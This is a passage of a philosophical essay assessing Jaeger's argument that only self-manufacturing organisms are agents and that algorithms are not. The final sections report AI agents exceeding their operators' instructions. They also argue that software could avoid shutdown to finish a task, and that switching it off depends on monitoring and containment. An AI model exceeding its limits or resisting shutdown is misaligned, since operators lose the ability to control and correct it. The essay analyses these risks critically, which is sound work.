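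One of their cases concerns Jaeger's basic norm of staying alive. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die shortly after the breeding season. Males kept away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the only way to tell whether this frenzy is adaptive is to count offspring, which brings the explanation back to natural selection. Jaeger can partly answer this by appealing to organizational continuity, because a male that fathers young helps to continue his organization beyond his own death. But this answer doesn't cover a worker bee that stings and dies without offspring. It also changes the norm to include more than the organism's own survival.

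DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticize a 2022 paper by Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh. They discuss the tradition of Rosen, Hofmeyr and Jaeger separately and criticize it more mildly. They accept that the parts of a cell maintain one another, but they think biologists can explain this without mentioning agency. On this view, Jaeger's biology still holds, and "agency" is an optional name for part of it.

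Jaeger can reply with the reproducer argument. If natural selection can build complex adaptations only in systems that already maintain themselves, it can't fully explain why such systems have goals. Selection may explain why *E. coli* uses glucose before lactose, but it could produce that preference only because there were already cells that needed energy. The strength of this reply depends on how life began. Spiegelman's RNA evolved without maintaining itself, and if selection among similar molecules led gradually to the first cells, selection helps explain even their most basic goals.

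The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. In his view, agency is a phenomenon to explain, like photosynthesis, rather than a rival to mechanism or selection. Photosynthesis is real even though chemists can describe it as light absorption and electron transfer. Natural selection gave animals eyes, but we still need optics and neuroscience to understand vision. This is a good answer to the claim that selection leaves nothing to explain. But Ball also concedes that mechanisms can explain agency, whereas Walsh and Jaeger want explanations by goals as well.

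Ball's idea of an agent also differs from Jaeger's. Ball counts a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its prey. On Jaeger's account, a phage has no goals because it doesn't make itself. Phages also can't propel themselves and mostly drift into their hosts.

Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood her proposal. She thinks agency results from ordinary physical processes and regards its presence across the living world as a testable hypothesis. The philosopher Samir Okasha was more doubtful, saying that "agency" is often just a grander name for plasticity, the ability of organisms to respond differently as conditions change, which biologists have always recognised. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a modest use for goals. Explanations that mention goals can be shorter than step-by-step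 ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, although they may also leave things out. That would justify talk of goals as a research tool, but Jaeger makes the stronger claim that goals are real.

None of these replies points to an established research programme. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter, who are sympathetic to the idea, told Quanta Magazine what such a programme would need, including ways to measure different dimensions of agency. Jaeger himself writes that the theory of closure remains largely disconnected from experimental work on regulation. So the critics are right about the lack of results, but this doesn't refute the claim that organisms are organized differently from machines.

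### Organizational and ecological accounts

A research programme would also need agreement on what to measure. In *The Being of Living Beings*, a 2026 project description, Walsh says there is little agreement on what agency is. He counts his own ecological approach, which bases agency on behaviour, as one of the two most prominent. Its main rival, the organizational approach of Moreno and Mossio, bases agency on closure and the regulation of exchanges with the surroundings.

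The organizational account draws a strict line between agents and everything else, but the ecological account does not. Fulda defends the ecological account by comparing agency to viscosity. Honey and water both resist flow, although they consist of different molecules, and physicists can study this resistance without saying exactly how many molecules make a fluid. He thinks biologists can study agency the same way and accept some borderline cases.

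Fulda also objects that closure ties goals too tightly to survival. If an animal's temperature regulation aims to cool it slightly and fails, the animal will usually live. It has missed a goal, but its closure is intact. An organizational theorist could reply that the failure makes survival a little less likely, but this won't be true of every goal an animal has.

Jaeger uses both accounts, but if he wants a sharp line between organisms and machines, he has to get it from closure. The ecological account doesn't specify what agents are made of, which Fulda regards as an advantage. Walsh's linked definitions of goal, repertoire and affordance don't mention metabolism, so they don't exclude a robot that adjusts its actions to reach the same end under changing conditions. Fulda's reason for excluding guided missiles would also exclude the robot, but it adds a condition about where goals come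 from.

### Self-copying code

The argument from evolution adds another difference between organisms and machines. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. The copy contains no material from the original, and it can usually start copying itself as soon as it runs. It doesn't have to grow or build its own copying machinery. In Griesemer's terms, the worm is a replicator, not a reproducer.

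Code of this kind can still evolve if its copies vary and some spread better than others. Jaeger's argument implies only that such a system must include agents somewhere, just as a virus depends on a living cell. Here the agents are the people who build the computers and keep them running.

Jaeger argues that whatever evolves is or contains an agent, but not that every agent can reproduce. A mule is normally sterile, yet it repairs its own tissues and looks for food, so on his account it is an agent. The fact that code isn't a reproducer therefore doesn't show that it can't be an agent. If a machine maintained itself as a mule does, its inability to reproduce wouldn't count against it.

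## Why Jaeger denies that machines can be agents

Jaeger denies that machines are agents because, unlike the mule, they don't rebuild their own bodies. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent has intrinsic goals.
2. Only a system that manufactures itself has intrinsic goals.
3. No algorithm manufactures itself.

If all three claims are true, no algorithm is an agent. The first is a definition that computer scientists needn't accept. The third looks trivially true, because a sequence of operations can't build anything without hardware to run it. It's fairer to ask whether a whole AI system, hardware included, makes itself.

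### Testing a running system for closure

A large language model running in a data centre, for example, has weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output.

| Part | What it does | What the system can do for it | What people do for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how input becomes output | Help to train a successor | Choose the training data and targets |
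| Code | Trains and runs the model | Write and correct it | Decide what to run |
| Chips | Carry out the computation | Move work away from a faulty chip | Make, install and replace them |
| Power | Drives the chips | Use less of it | Generate and deliver it |
| Cooling | Keeps the chips at a safe temperature | Adjust pumps and fans | Build and repair the equipment |

The need for power doesn't count against the system, because organisms also need energy from outside. Cooling resembles the way a cell regulates its internal environment. The weights and the code can also form a loop, if a model writes the training code that produces the next model's weights. This pair might meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure.

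It fails Rosen and Hofmeyr's stricter condition that the system must make everything that does the producing. The chips do the producing here, and neither the weights nor the code can make a chip. So Jaeger is right about current AI systems if he uses the stricter condition.

Jaeger argues in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026, that even if software controlled the chip factory, something would have to build the factory's machines. Something else would have to build the machines that build those, and so on until people step in. But a cell avoids this kind of regress because its ribosomes help make the proteins for new ribosomes, and a group of factories that made all of one another's machines would avoid it too. Jaeger thinks this would take code that turns directly into hardware, and he knows of no such technology. That is an engineering obstacle, and he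 doesn't prove that it is permanent. If engineers overcame it, the agent would be the whole industrial system, not the language model inside it.

Jaeger also told Sheffield that between prompts ChatGPT exists only as magnetic bits on a disk, which someone can save and restart, while an organism works to stay alive even in a coma. This difference matters less than he suggests, because clinics freeze human embryos for years, which stops their metabolism, and many develop normally after thawing. A thawed embryo still differs from a restarted model because it must go back to making itself, while the model only goes back to computing.

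### Training and natural selection

An obvious objection to the claim that only self-manufacture creates goals is that neither the model nor the bacterium chose its goals. People gave the model its goals through training, and natural selection gave the bacterium its goals. If an outside origin disqualifies the model as an agent, it should disqualify the bacterium as well.

On the Brain Inspired podcast, Jaeger accepted that evolution produced the bacterium's ability to tell sugar from poison, but said the ability still counts as a basic form of judgment because a bacterium has to work to keep existing. Sugar helps it do that, while a computer continues to exist whether or not it performs well.

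This argument is better than the one he stressed in 2023, that programmers and data scientists supply an algorithm's objectives. It depends less on where a goal comes from than on what the system stands to lose. It also gives a sensible result for a bacterium that engineers have modified to produce insulin. The engineers imposed that goal, but the bacterium still feeds and repairs itself, so it has goals of its own.

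A harder case for Jaeger would be a program that earns money to pay for its server, and that the hosting company deletes if it can't pay. Jaeger and colleagues say that designers can impose an imitation of motivation, but that true motivation comes only from fragility and mortality. This program would be mortal in a sense. Jaeger could reply that it rebuilds nothing, since its payments only induce other people to maintain the hardware. But then the risk of ceasing to exist isn't enough for agency, and self-manufacture must explain the difference. It isn't obvious why making one's own parts should create a goal when paying for them does not.

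Roli and colleagues add a weaker argument. They say that an AI system's inputs determine its outputs, apart from some randomness, so none of its actions come from the history of its internal organization. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that a model's weights are such a history, and that the text it is processing adds a short-term one. The commenter is right, because two models with different training can respond differently to the same prompt, so this argument doesn't separate models from organisms.

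### Software and hardware

Jaeger also argues that machines and organisms are embodied differently. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such division, because its DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy the DNA. Jaeger argues that putting software into a robot doesn't remove the division, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program, whereas a bacterium makes its own receptors and flagella.

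As an argument about agency, this mostly repeats the point about self-manufacture, since a system whose code built its hardware would be making itself. But Jaeger also uses it to deny that anyone could transfer a mind to a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have defended that possibility with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. No single replacement seems to end your mind, so your mind apparently depends on what the parts do and not on what they are made of.

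Jaeger compares replacing the brain's neurons with devices to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as the wood rotted. A plank has a fixed shape and job, but a neuron repairs itself, responds to chemicals and to neighbouring cells of other kinds, and changes with its history. Jaeger argues that nobody can list everything a neuron might do, so nobody can know that a device does all of it. Carpenters can also replace planks while the ship is in dock, whereas surgeons can't shut the brain down while they work.

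His argument shows that success would be hard to verify, but not that the replacement must fail. A device may only have to reproduce the functions that matter to the person's mind, which may be far fewer than all the things a neuron could ever do. Jaeger was more cautious on Brain Inspired. He agreed that you would remain the same person after losing a few neurons, at least for a while, and called the point of failure an empirical question. He expected trouble partly because the devices couldn't maintain themselves, so you would need to have them repaired from time to time. People with pacemakers already need similar maintenance, and they are still agents on his account because the rest of the body continues to make itself.

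### Levin's objection to a sharp line

Pacemakers raise the question of how much of a body engineers could replace before it stopped being an agent. The biologist Michael Levin thinks such questions have no answer, because no sharp line separates organisms from machines. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he gives the example of a cyborg that is half human cells and half circuitry. In his view, calling something a machine or an agent is a proposal about how to deal with it. You can rewire a clock, reset the goal of a thermostat, train a dog and reason with a person, and experiments will show which approach works on a given system. He also asks why only evolution should be able to make minds, when engineers can use trial and error too and combine it with deliberate design.

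In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger allows that life could have a chemistry very different from ours, though he thinks present metal and silicon technology is too rigid for it. Roli and colleagues suggest that engineers could get past the limits of algorithms by building robots from living cells. In 2023 Jaeger predicted that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. He would count the result as a living system, so it wouldn't be an exception to his theory.

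The half-and-half cyborg is a harder case for Jaeger. He and his colleagues assert a "discrete discontinuity" between the living and the non-living, but a cyborg that makes half of its own parts doesn't clearly belong on either side. On Brain Inspired, Jaeger admitted that current ideas of closure are too static because they treat it as either present or absent. He wants an account that covers several levels of organization, including whole animals and ecosystems. If that account allowed for degrees of closure, it would make better sense of cyborgs, but he would have to give up the sharp line between living and non-living.

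Levin's examples don't show that the distinction is only a matter of which tools we choose. A distinction can be real even if its boundary is gradual, as with day and night. And whether a system replaces its own worn-out parts doesn't depend on how anyone plans to interact with it. Levin largely agrees that the machines people have built so far are nothing like life, though he expects that to change soon. He and Jaeger therefore disagree much less about today's machines than about what "agent" means.

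### Small and large worlds

Jaeger's last contrast, which he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, is between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is well defined. Chess is a small world because its rules determine which moves are legal in any position, even though the number of possible games is astronomical. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading and most problems are not well defined, so an animal has to work out what a problem is before it can solve it.

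Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because of a regress:

1. To solve a problem by searching for the best answer, a system needs a defined set of options to search.
2. To define that set, it has to pick out the features of the situation that matter.
3. Picking them out is itself a search for the best answer, so it needs its own defined set of options.
4. Defining this new set raises the same problem again, and so on without end.

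This is the problem of relevance. AI researchers have studied a narrower version since the 1960s under the name "frame problem".

Roli and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that has to open coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. The block has a hard, sharp corner that would crack a coconut, but the robot can't deduce this from the block's use as a paperweight. It could bump into the corner while moving at random, but it would have no way to recognize that "hard and sharp" is a useful discovery while "moves to the left" is not. If opening the coconut takes several steps, the robot also gets no sign of progress until the last one succeeds. It can work out how to use the block only if its programmers have already supplied the right facts, such as that coconuts are breakable and that sharp corners break breakable things.

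The example suits a robot with hand-written rules better than a current language model. Training on text gives a model a lot of information about corners, shells and improvised tools, and it can suggest hitting the coconut against the block even if no programmer entered that rule. Roli and colleagues anticipated this reply, and say that a deep-learning system's categories are still implicit in its training data and that its designers still choose the measure of success. But if any use that a model finds counts as implicit in its data, no performance could refute their claim. People also learn from experience that hard corners break things, and we don't usually say that this prevents them from discovering a new use for an engine block.

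The regress argument doesn't fully support Jaeger's conclusion, because his own example of the bacterium shows how the regress can stop. A bacterium inherits receptors that respond to some chemicals, because ancestors with less useful receptors died out. It therefore doesn't have to examine every chemical and calculate which ones matter. Training could do much the same for a neural network by adjusting its weights until it responds to useful features and ignores others, so the network wouldn't have to define relevance from scratch each time either.

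Jaeger and colleagues reply that algorithms don't solve the problem of relevance because they "never even encounter it". In their view, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so nothing is relevant *to it*. A trained network picks out what matters to the people who use it. This may be true, but it repeats the claim about intrinsic goals, so the regress no longer gives a separate reason to deny that machines are agents. It also gives no reason to expect machines to be bad at finding what is relevant to us.

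### How his forecasts have fared

In his 2023 paper, which a journal published in February 2024, Jaeger listed seven abilities that make up general intelligence. He thought that algorithms could handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four were common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He concluded that algorithms "cannot compete with us" on tasks that require these four, including ill-defined tasks. He also called it "extremely unlikely" at the time that an autonomous general AI with goals at odds with ours would escape its computing environment.

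The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable test of Jaeger's forecast about ill-defined tasks. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported 2.5 per cent for the best agent, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the results still fall below the professional standard, and a client's brief removes some of the vagueness Jaeger had in mind, but algorithms can now compete on such work. The increase also counts against his statement on Brain Inspired in July 2026 that models were reaching a plateau.

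OpenAI's autonomous agents repeatedly exceeded their instructions in 2026. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaviour that the company had published (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). Jaeger's forecast concerned *general* AI, so these cases don't strictly refute it, but they show that software can act outside the limits its operators set, even if it has no goals in his sense.

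The mathematical results of 2026 challenge Jaeger's argument less, because he had already granted that algorithms could outperform people at proofs with many steps, and because people posed the questions. The results are a greater problem for Roli and colleagues, who wrote that mathematical discovery depends on insights that are not algorithmic. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*).

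None of this refutes the claim that algorithms aren't agents, since a program can complete a freelance project without having anything at stake. It does weaken the inference from a lack of agency to a lack of ability. Jaeger thought that a system without its own goals couldn't deal with ambiguity, but the evidence now suggests that it often can when people give it goals.

### Whether danger requires agency

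Roli and colleagues think that fears that AI threatens humanity's existence are greatly exaggerated. They argue that no machine of the present kind will want anything, including to replace us. They consider Facebook more likely to kill us than a hostile computer network like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. They expect the real harm to come from specialised algorithms that change society and weaken people's control over their own lives.

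Jaeger has the same concern about human users. He said on Brain Inspired that companies that replace staff with AI may keep one person in the process just to take the blame when something goes wrong. In the 2023 paper he calls for regulation and for designs that make it easy to tell algorithms from people. He cites Dennett's warning that "counterfeit people" are at least as serious a threat as counterfeit money. These recommendations are sensible whether or not his theory of agency is correct.

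The argument that machines are safe because they want nothing is much weaker. A virus isn't an agent on Jaeger's account, yet viruses kill people. Software can also resist its operators without any drive to survive. If its task is to finish a project and a shutdown would prevent that, avoiding the shutdown helps it finish, whether the goal came from the program or from its user. Jaeger has dismissed one such scenario, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, partly by arguing that people can always switch it off. Whether they can depends on how well they monitor and contain the software, which a theory of agency can't settle.

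Jaeger does think a true artificial agent would be dangerous. He said on Brain Inspired that it would have its own agenda and, like a cat, wouldn't necessarily do what you wanted. He therefore asks why anyone would build one.
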